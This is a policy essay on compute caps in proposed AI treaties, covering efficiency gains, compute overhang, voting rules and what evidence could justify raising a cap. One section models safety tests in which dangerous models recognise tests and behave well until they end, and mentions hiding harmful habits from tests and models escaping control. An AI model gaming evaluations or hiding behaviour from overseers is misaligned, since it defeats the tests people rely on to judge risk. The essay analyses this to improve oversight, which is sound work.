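OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as the company's much older GPT-3, but scores substantially higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calculates from this comparison that methods became two to five times as efficient each year.

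A model's "effective compute" is its training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If methods have become three times as efficient since last year, a run of 10^24 FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10^24 FLOP in last year's terms. A cap limits only the number of operations, so the effective compute it allows rises as methods improve.

### How fast methods improve

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper that analyzed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, relating their errors to their size and the amount of text they learned from. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell a little under threefold a year. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or about 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year.

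A later estimate is about twice as high. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 tests. To separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, they compared three families of Llama models, each trained the same way at several sizes. Their central estimate is sixfold a year, but the range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. Most of that uncertainty comes from the newest family, which implies 20-fold a year and which they trust least.

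Ho and colleagues also estimate that capability would rise by about 0.3 points a year on their scale even if training compute stayed fixed. The most capable models have been gaining about 0.55 points a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A cap might therefore slow progress by only about half.

The highest figures are for catching up, which means reaching a capability that a larger model has already shown. MIRI, the institute behind Scher and colleagues' treaty proposal, studied models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It found that the compute needed fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year, depending on how the results are averaged. Rates for individual capability levels ranged from about twofold to almost 30,000-fold, and a commenter argued that such a spread made the method unreliable. The post's overall estimate is 20-fold a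 year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

The commenter's own forecast was similar. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. He predicted that a year later somebody would match its score with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. If so, a capability that once took almost four times the compute allowed by a 10^24 FLOP cap would take less than a third of the allowed compute a year later.

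All these estimates rest on limited data, and companies often don't publish how much compute they used. Epoch AI reports that the researcher Parker Whitfill has criticized the 2024 paper, arguing that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than it found. At that rate, a cap would barely loosen. Epoch AI's newsletter still gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50.

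### What happens to a 10^24 cap in three years

If training methods become three times as efficient each year, they are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as efficient after three years. A run of 10^24 FLOP would then produce a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP three years earlier. To keep the permitted capability constant, governments would have to divide the cap by 27.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source of the rate | Starting-year compute that a 10^24 run matches after three years | Cap that would hold capability constant |
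|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 10^27 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP |

With a tenfold yearly gain, the strictest proposed ceiling (10^24 FLOP) would allow after three years what the loosest (10^27 FLOP) would have allowed at the start. With a threefold yearly gain, this would take a little over six years. The table leaves out MIRI's figures because they measure how quickly developers catch up with existing models, so they don't apply to models that haven't been built yet.

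A successful cap could therefore stop working even if no one raises it. If models become dangerous at the capability that 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have produced in the first year, and efficiency triples every year, legal models would pass that point in less than three years.

### Whether a treaty would slow the gains

These rates come from years in which companies could research freely and train ever larger models. Progress might be slower under a cap, because some improvements help large models much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that ten years of better methods may have made training only about 20 times as efficient at 10^16 FLOP, whereas an earlier overall estimate was 22,000 times. Some of the measured progress may therefore have come from using a few good ideas at larger scales, which a cap would prevent. But the experiments used no more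 than 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of a 10^24 cap, so the results may not hold near the cap.

Research also uses compute. A commenter on the forum post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most past clever ideas would never have appeared without cheaper compute, because researchers find them by trial and error.

Scher and colleagues would restrict such research as well as the size of training runs. Inspectors could check that the code for large permitted runs contained no new methods. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that these checks work only on chips that inspectors monitor, so they can't rule out progress in secret data centres. A treaty that bans this research might slow the loosening of the cap without stopping it.

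Existing large models could make a cap loosen faster through distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger "teacher" model. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Developers could use today's large models as teachers under Scher and colleagues' plan, but not under Miotti's draft. Distillation cannot by itself take a model beyond the best existing teacher. A cap might therefore loosen quickly at first, while developers catch up with models trained before it, and more slowly afterwards.

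Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, and a cap that counted only that run would miss these gains. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, cite estimates that later tuning and other enhancements can improve a model as much as increasing its training compute 5 to 20 times. Another method is to use more compute when running the finished model, for instance by letting it reason for longer. Ord, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, expects the shift to this method to profoundly affect how governments can regulate AI. Caputo warns that laws based on the main training run could lose their effect just as new methods made models more dangerous.

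### Reasons to move the number down or up

Better methods don't automatically mean governments should lower a threshold. Heim and Koessler discuss thresholds that trigger oversight rather than bans, but most of their reasons also apply to a cap.

| Development | Direction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods improve | Down | The same compute produces a more capable model |
| Attackers become more numerous or more able | Down | The same model could do more harm |
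| Researchers learn that models above the threshold pose little risk | Up | The original level was cautious because nobody knew |
| Society gets better at handling AI, or AI helps defenders more than attackers | Up | The same model would do less harm |
| Better methods or cheaper chips let more developers reach the threshold | Up | Rules burden small companies and cost more to enforce |

The rate of algorithmic progress is therefore an upper limit on how fast a cap might need to fall. If methods improved threefold a year but hospitals, banks and power companies also became much harder to attack, the right cap after three years might be well above 3.7 × 10^22.

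The last reason in the table differs from the others because the models above the threshold are just as dangerous as before. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that a regulator who raises a threshold to save costs accepts more risk. They also criticise the EU's AI Act for telling the European Commission to consider "increased hardware efficiency" when updating its threshold, although cheaper chips let more developers train a model without changing how dangerous it is. The Act doesn't mention better knowledge of the risks or changes in society.

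Lowering a cap would also make it harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues would leave 16 H100s unmonitored. If each chip performed a thousand trillion operations per second without pause, the 16 would need almost two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only 27 days to reach 3.7 × 10^22. Governments that lowered the cap that far would probably also have to search for much smaller groups of chips.

### The politics of leaving it alone

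After a few quiet years, the technical evidence could favour a lower cap just as the lack of a catastrophe made it easier to win support for a higher one. Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP, and one group of countries wants to cut it to 3.7 × 10^22 while another wants to raise it to 10^25. Leaving it unchanged would look like a compromise, but if methods are improving threefold a year, the second group would get the effective increase it wanted after about two years without a vote to raise the cap.

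Countries that want a looser cap would therefore only need to block changes. A voting rule that made the cap hard to raise would also make it hard to lower, and the longer governments waited, the more drastic a correction would look. After three years, restoring the cap's original strictness would mean lowering it to 1/27 of the old limit, which would ban many runs that companies had been making legally and without harm. Officials would have to defend this to voters who had seen no disaster, and they would lack the kind of damage measurements that helped governments tighten the ozone treaty.

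Critics could also argue that people once feared models of a certain capability, that companies now train such models legally under the cap, and that nothing terrible has happened. This can be a good argument, because an eroding cap lets developers test capabilities it once ruled out. If methods have become 27 times as efficient, years of harmless use are evidence that danger didn't begin at the capability that required 10^25 FLOP when the cap began.

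The argument holds only if the new models have reached that capability. Officials should test them for it, since the efficiency estimates are too uncertain to rely on. People must also have used the models widely and for long enough that the danger would probably have become apparent. If developers kept a model behind strict safeguards, its good record may be due to the safeguards.

Even then, the record mainly supports leaving the cap where it is rather than restoring its original strictness. Raising it from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP after three years would allow models equivalent to those trained with 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in the starting year, ten times the most that the harmless record covers.

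### What accumulated chips could do

Mistakenly raising a cap could also do more damage the longer the cap has been in place. If companies keep buying chips to run existing models, they build up a compute overhang, which is computing capacity they could use for training as soon as the law allowed it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has recently grown about fivefold a year. If capacity kept growing at that pace during a three-year cap, developers could afterwards train with 125 times as much compute as before. If methods had also become 27 times as efficient, effective compute would increase more than 3,000-fold, perhaps within months of the cap's removal.

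Raising the cap by a factor of ten would let a training run use only ten times as much compute, however many chips had accumulated. The stock of chips would determine how many developers could reach the new limit and how soon. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. If each chip performed a thousand trillion operations per second, 100,000 chips could reach 10^25 FLOP in little more than a day. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would therefore begin with a large overhang of chips.

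AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that an overhang matters only if governments suddenly lift the cap or developers evade it, and if developers can then catch up with where they would have been. It is unclear how far they could catch up. Developers learn from each increase in the size of training runs, so a run of 10^28 FLOP would go better for a company that had completed one of 10^27 a year earlier. Without a cap, better models would also have brought in money and helped with research. A cap removes some of these advantages, so the jump in capabilities should be smaller than one would expect from the number of chips. AI Impacts suggests raising a cap gradually to reduce the problem.

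A separate AI Impacts analysis found no similar overhang in other technologies, so the worry has little historical support. However, a reader replied that AI might differ because its main bottleneck could be compute, which will keep getting cheaper during a pause.

Researchers also disagree about whether faster progress after a pause would make the pause harmful. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer whose available compute keeps growing while it waits. A 12-month pause at the start reduces later risk by about seven times as much as it adds during the wait. A pause that begins after about 13 months increases total risk, because the developer by then has a more dangerous AI model. These results assume that the risk of each step forward rises only in proportion to its speed. If risk rises faster than that, catching up quickly could cancel the benefit of an early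 pause.

In another model, from *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a long pause leaves less time to respond if somebody breaks it. A trailing developer needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but less than six after two years of full compliance. The 12-month figure is an assumption, so the result illustrates how an overhang could shorten the warning time and is not a prediction.

A treaty could limit chips as well as training. Scher and colleagues propose that governments locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor their use. That would make secret training harder, but companies could still accumulate chips for running models. A proposal for a "hardwired pause", published in October 2026, goes further. As three of its authors explain in Mint, governments would halt production of chips that can train new models, allow only chips that run approved models, and then phase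 out the older chips.

They think such a pause could last a decade or more. Its length would depend partly on how fast training becomes more efficient, since better methods would make cheating easier to hide. They concede it might fail if governments didn't find enough of the existing chips. If it worked, a later decision to allow larger models would take effect slowly, because companies would first have to build the chips to train them.

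## How could a treaty allow justified increases and resist unjustified ones?

A treaty could let governments raise the cap only after an independent body accepts evidence that larger models are safe enough. Years without a catastrophe would not count as such evidence. The drafts by Miotti and by Scher and colleagues both provide for changing the cap, but their articles on changing it set no standard of evidence for an ordinary increase. Voting rules, automatic reductions and public records could also help. Any safeguard that blocks unjustified increases can also block justified ones.

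### Who could change the cap under the draft treaties

Under Miotti's draft treaty, member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ceiling. Article III recognises that dangerous systems will need less compute over time, partly because people find better ways of prompting finished models. The draft's opening summary concludes that the thresholds "will need to be lowered". But the article commits states only to reviewing and updating them, so a government could oppose every reduction at these reviews and still comply.

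An international agency would have the power to change the number, but states promise only to negotiate in good faith about creating it. Once it existed, the agency could lift the ban if it had "compelling evidence" that it could safely build AI at or above human level, which is a demanding standard. It could also "adjust" the threshold, but the draft sets no standard for adjustments. A tenfold increase might count as lifting the ban or as an adjustment. The articles on revision also don't specify what majority a decision would need. Because the agency would do its own research on very powerful systems, it would have a stake in the rules it set. Critics objected to a similar arrangement in the 1970s, when NIH regulated research that it also funded.

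Scher and colleagues give the decision to an Executive Council that would at first consist of only the United States and China. A technical body under a Director-General proposes changes to the thresholds, and either government can veto them. If American developers persuaded the US government to seek a higher cap, China could still refuse. The veto is much weaker protection if both governments want the increase, for instance because both have mistaken ten years without a disaster for evidence that the cap is unnecessary.

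The veto also applies to reductions. The Director-General may change a threshold immediately if inaction poses a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. One government could therefore block every lasting reduction, even as better training methods allowed developers to build more capable models under the same cap.

The wording of this emergency power allows increases as well as reductions. Suppose intelligence agencies discovered a secret project training models above the cap. A government might argue that its own developers had to catch up, and that holding them back was the real security risk. Models trained during a 30-day increase would still exist after it ended, whereas a 30-day reduction would only delay some training. In 30 days, 100,000 chips each performing a thousand trillion operations per second could complete a run of 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP,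 260 times the original ceiling. It would be safer to let the Director-General lower thresholds in an emergency but not raise them.

Scher and colleagues suggest when governments might lift the restrictions. The conditions include a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems act as intended), an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligent AI, and strong controls on misuse. Meeting them would be the right kind of evidence because it would take achievements, not just an absence of accidents. But Scher and colleagues leave the details open and seem to be describing when to end the whole regime, not when to allow a modest increase from 10^24 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

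Under their draft, a developer who wants to use between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP for a training run must first provide the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors must then both approve the run in writing. The articles on thresholds place no comparable burden on a government that wants to raise the limit.

### What evidence could justify an increase

A treaty could put the burden of proof on whoever wants the higher cap, as American law has done for medicines since 1962. But requiring reasons isn't enough, since presidents could raise the computer export limit even when auditors found their reasons inadequate. A compute treaty would have to make an increase invalid unless the independent body had accepted the evidence.

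The best evidence on whether an increase is justified would come from a model above the cap, which the cap normally forbids. Scher and colleagues' draft would let the technical body authorise exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, including runs above 10^24 FLOP under its supervision. Researchers could then train one model of the proposed size in a secure facility and test it before anyone else could legally build one. The experiment would carry some of the risk that the cap exists to prevent, especially if the danger is that a model might escape human control.

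Suppose officials think there is a 50% chance that such a model is dangerous. A dangerous model would pass their safety test 30% of the time, and a safe one would pass 95% of the time. If the model passes, the probability that it is dangerous falls to 24%:

(0.5 × 0.30) ÷ (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.24

A single pass is therefore better evidence than any number of years without an incident under a fully effective cap, which would leave the probability at 50%. But few people would accept a 24% chance of a dangerous model. If the treaty required a probability below 1%, the model would have to pass four independent tests of this quality, and that rule would reject about 19% of safe models.

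Officials who started out 90% sure that a model was dangerous would need it to pass six tests, a standard that would reject more than a quarter of safe models. Governments are unlikely to agree on a starting estimate, and a treaty can't make them, but it can specify how many tests a model must pass and how good the tests must be. Members would have to agree on these requirements before they knew whose model would be tested first. Otherwise, they would probably argue for whichever standard suited their own developers.

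This calculation assumes that models behave the same way in tests as in ordinary use. A dangerous model that recognised a test might behave well until the test ended. The table shows what happens if some dangerous models recognise every test and always pass, while the rest still pass 30% of the time.

| Share of dangerous models that recognise tests | Probability of danger after one pass | After two passes |
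|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 9% |
| Half | 41% | 38% |
| 90% | 49% | 50% |
| All | 51% | 53% |

If half of dangerous models recognise tests, passing a second test adds little evidence of safety, because a model that recognised and passed the first will do the same on the next. If all dangerous models recognise tests, passing is slight evidence of danger, because they always pass and safe models occasionally fail.

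Officials wouldn't know which row of the table applied to them, and this problem may get worse as models grow. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a post from 30 November 2026, acknowledges that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. Behavioural tests would then be least reliable for the models a higher cap would allow.

One remedy is to examine how a model works as well as how it behaves. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on how well its developers can look inside it. Scher and colleagues think researchers can identify some internal features but cannot yet understand most of what happens in a large model. Researchers could also train a small model to hide a harmful habit and measure how often the tests catch it. Officials could then replace the assumed 30%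 with a measured rate, though that rate might not hold for a larger model that had learned to hide something on its own.

### Voting rules and what happens without a vote

Governments could require a larger majority to raise the cap than to lower it. In a council of 12, seven votes might be enough for a reduction and nine for an increase. Four governments could then block an increase, but blocking a reduction would take six. The thresholds would differ because members can reverse a needless reduction at the next meeting, but may be unable to recall models that developers trained after an unjustified increase.

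The whaling commission and the ozone treaty also require large majorities, but they use the same rule for loosening limits as for tightening them. A large majority is most useful when developers have won over a few governments. If all 12 governments mistakenly believe that ten quiet years have proved large models harmless, the increase will pass under any voting rule.

The Council in Scher and colleagues' draft has only two members, so it can't require different majorities for different decisions. The draft could still favour caution by letting an emergency reduction last until both governments voted to end it, instead of lapsing after 30 days. Either government could then keep a reduction in force. But a country with weaker AI companies might use this power to hold back the leading country, which might refuse to sign a treaty that allowed it.

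A treaty could also lower the cap automatically as training methods improve, unless members voted to keep it where it was. Countries that wanted looser limits would then have to win a vote instead of blocking one. The ozone treaty is a partial precedent, since governments wrote the dates for its reductions into the agreement.

However, a fixed schedule can't account for a breakthrough. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer design alone cut the necessary compute 7.2-fold, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. To keep pace with threefold yearly gains in efficiency, the limit on unmonitored chips would also have to drop from 16 H100s to less than one within three years. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better training methods, partly to avoid a future in which governments have to monitor ordinary people's computers.

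The cap could be lowered only when annual tests showed that the best permitted models had become more capable, rather than on a fixed schedule. Developers would then have a reason to make their models look weak, so inspectors would need to run the tests themselves. They would have access to the models because developers in the monitored range must provide copies on request.

It also matters whether the treaty puts the cap in its main text or in a separate document. Scher and colleagues include figures in the text to make their proposal concrete, but suggest that such details might belong in separate documents. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, each country agrees the details of inspections with the International Atomic Energy Agency, so those details can change without a new treaty. Putting the cap in an annex would make it easier to correct, but also easier to loosen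 for bad reasons.

### Protecting the people who judge the evidence

A body that decides whether the evidence justifies raising the cap needs protection from governments that want it raised. Central banks are the usual comparison. Many governments let them set interest rates because politicians might otherwise cut rates to win the next election, even if that harmed the economy later.

Scher and colleagues' Director-General would have less protection than that. The Council appoints the Director-General for a four-year term, which it can renew once or end early. A Director-General hoping for a second term would have good reason not to reject an increase that both governments wanted. A single longer term, with dismissal only for misconduct, would reduce this pressure, but governments would then have to entrust a national security question to an official they couldn't remove for a decision they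 thought was bad.

The comparison with central banks is also limited, because a compute agency might go for decades without the regular feedback that central bankers get from figures on prices and employment. Outsiders can use the same figures to criticise central bankers. A compute agency that was too strict could have the same record as one that was exactly right, so independence would protect its mistakes as well as its good decisions.

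The agency would also need to see for itself what developers were doing. Amodei proposes that a law require "embedded evaluators", outside experts with access similar to an employee's. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that he compares this to bank supervision, in which regulators work alongside a bank's staff. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, supports the idea but says companies have so far given evaluators less than the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

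### Small steps and reversible decisions

Members could limit each increase to a doubling, so that a tenfold rise would take four separate decisions. Experts could study the new models before each further increase. But if methods also improve threefold a year, doubling the cap once a year would increase effective compute sixfold a year.

Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60–90 days, which an agency could extend, before developers may use a much more capable model to improve its successors. A similar delay after each increase in the cap would give researchers time to test the new models. Getting through the delay without a catastrophe would be little evidence of safety, because a danger with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe each year would do so within 90 days only about 2.6% of the time. The next increase should therefore depend on what researchers found during the wait.

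Members could undo an increase only if they could withdraw the models it had allowed. Miotti's draft would require states to rehearse stopping a training run and cutting off online access to a dangerous model. The treaty could make a successful rehearsal a condition of every increase. But once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone can keep a copy. Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from using the large models whose weights are already public. A cautious treaty might therefore allow a larger model but forbid its developer to publish the weights until the next review.

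Each request to raise the cap should compare the proposed level with the original cap as well as the current one, so that small increases don't add up unnoticed. Exceptions could also add up. Scher and colleagues would allow them above the cap for safety research, medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Each might be sensible, but together they could turn a ban into a licensing system. A published list of exceptions would at least let outsiders see this happening.

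### A public record of what happened under the cap

A treaty body could publish near misses, illegal training runs and the results of tests on permitted models. Voters and new officials would then have more evidence about the risk than the absence of a catastrophe. The body could also keep a record of why the founders chose the original cap and how much danger they expected without one, so that later officials wouldn't mistake the risk under the cap for the risk without it.

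Both drafts would collect some of this information. Under Miotti's draft, states would report dangerous capabilities and suspected violations to one another. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a technical body would share details of declared training runs with the United States and China. These reports would inform governments but not necessarily the public. According to UA.News, Amodei wants companies to disclose serious incidents publicly.

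Publishing everything would be dangerous, since an account of how a model nearly helped somebody build a weapon might help the next person succeed. Companies would also resist revealing commercial secrets. According to Diario TI, METR recently reported that Anthropic's progress in capabilities had almost doubled in a year, but that the company had withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons. The treaty body could promptly publish the number and severity of incidents and keep the technical details confidential. It would also need to publish how many inspections it had carried out, since reported violations might fall only because there were fewer inspections.

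### Would a limit on capability work better?

On 30 November 2026, Amodei and OpenAI both proposed limits based on AI systems' capabilities rather than on the compute used to train them. According to UA.News, Amodei considers two ways a law could slow the most powerful models. It could limit the computing power companies devote to expanding capabilities, or it could block models that pass a certain level of capability without adequate safety measures. He prefers the second and would let an agency set the thresholds. He calls stopping development altogether "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

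AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines this kind of "pacing" as moderating when developers build AI above a specified level of capability. The definition doesn't specify how long the delay should last, so it covers both a cap that governments intend to raise gradually and an indefinite ban.

OpenAI proposes "evolving limits" on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold in a series. For the first, they would have to show that people could monitor the model. OpenAI suggests measuring capability with several tests, including perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity is better. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. OpenAI's chief scientist,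 Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare.

A capability limit would solve one serious problem with a compute cap, which is that the cap loosens as training methods improve. The limit would apply to a model however little compute its developer had used. Both proposals also make progress depend on safeguards instead of time, which would make it harder to argue for an increase only because years had passed without incident.

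Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capabilities, but the main drawback is that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. If a regulator finds out after training that a model has crossed the line, the dangerous model already exists, and someone could steal it or it could cause harm inside the company. A compute cap, by contrast, applies before training begins. Carlsmith points out that developers depend on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments leverage over them.

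Perplexity is also a poor measure of particular dangers. A small improvement in average prediction might not change a model's knowledge of biology, or it might make the model useful to somebody building a weapon. Regulators would have to guess which perplexity is dangerous, just as the drafters of a compute cap have to guess how many FLOP are dangerous.

Under a capability limit, the prevention paradox still applies to the choice of threshold. If nobody has built a model above the threshold, years without a catastrophe can't show whether such a model would be dangerous. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive as saying that limits can rise "as confidence in safety measures increases". That confidence could come from tests that a dangerous model would probably fail. It could also come from years without a catastrophe, which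 might be due to luck or to the limit itself. A treaty would have to specify which kind of evidence could justify an increase.

OpenAI would also let the limits rise as "human capabilities grow", but does not define those capabilities. If people count as more capable when they work with AI, each new model could raise the limit for its successor, even if nobody had become better at controlling either model. A fixed human baseline would avoid this, but might make the limit too strict if AI tools did help people supervise other AI systems.

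Somebody would also have to decide whether a company's safeguards were adequate. Mowshowitz asks who would make that decision for the risk reports Amodei proposes, and thinks a determined company could satisfy the formal requirements without much real effort. People can dispute how to count FLOP, but they have far more room to disagree about whether a safety plan is good enough.

Anthropic's critics accuse it of seeking rules that would protect it from competitors. UA.News cites Tabarrok's reply that regulated companies usually gain influence slowly and behind closed doors, whereas people are debating AI rules in public. His reply is less reassuring about how a law would be administered after it passes, because after several quiet years, setting capability thresholds could become a routine matter for specialists that the companies still follow while the public loses interest.

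A treaty could combine a compute cap, which would stop the largest runs in advance, with a capability threshold, which would catch smaller models that turned out to be unexpectedly powerful. Scher and colleagues' draft already contains part of this combination, since the technical body may pause a permitted training run if monitoring reveals worrying abilities. To get an increase, developers would have to satisfy both limits, which would make the system safer but slower.

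### When a strict rule could destroy the treaty

A rule that makes a cap hard to raise can do serious harm if researchers have learned to build larger models safely. People would go without medicines and other benefits because a few governments refused to accept good evidence. The countries with the most to gain from larger models might then leave, as Japan left the whaling commission. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that world leaders might have to choose between the risk of someone else's secret project and the risk of leaving the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

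A stricter rule could increase the danger if it drove countries out of the treaty. Suppose a flexible treaty has a 20% chance of an unjustified increase over ten years. A stricter version cuts this to 5% but creates a separate 20% chance that a major country leaves. The chance of at least one of these happening is 24%, slightly worse than the flexible treaty's 20%. A departure could also do more damage than a modest increase, because the country that left would have no cap. If the stricter rule added only a 5% chance of departure, the combined chance would be about 10%, and the rule would probably be worth having.

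Nobody knows the real probabilities, but the comparison suggests that a treaty should demand strong evidence without making governments wait indefinitely for a decision. The treaty could require the independent body to rule on each request within six months and explain what further evidence would change its answer. A government whose request was refused could then seek that evidence instead of leaving the treaty. The 1976 rules on genetic engineering had no such procedure, which helps explain why revising them took until 1979.

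Exceptions for specific uses could also relieve some of the pressure to raise the cap. If a company had good evidence that a large model could help find cancer drugs, the technical body might authorise that model under supervision and leave the general cap unchanged. Patients would not have to wait for governments to agree that all models of that size were safe. But the exception would have to account for all the abilities of the model the developer built, because a general-purpose model trained to find cancer drugs might have many others, including some that the cap was meant to prevent.

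An expiry date is a riskier way to reassure reluctant governments. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely, so an arms treaty can survive such a decision. But if a compute cap expired after ten years, its defenders would need enough votes to renew it when a decade without a catastrophe had made the danger harder to believe in. A compulsory review after ten years would give governments the same opportunity to reconsider, but the cap would stay in force unless they agreed to change it.
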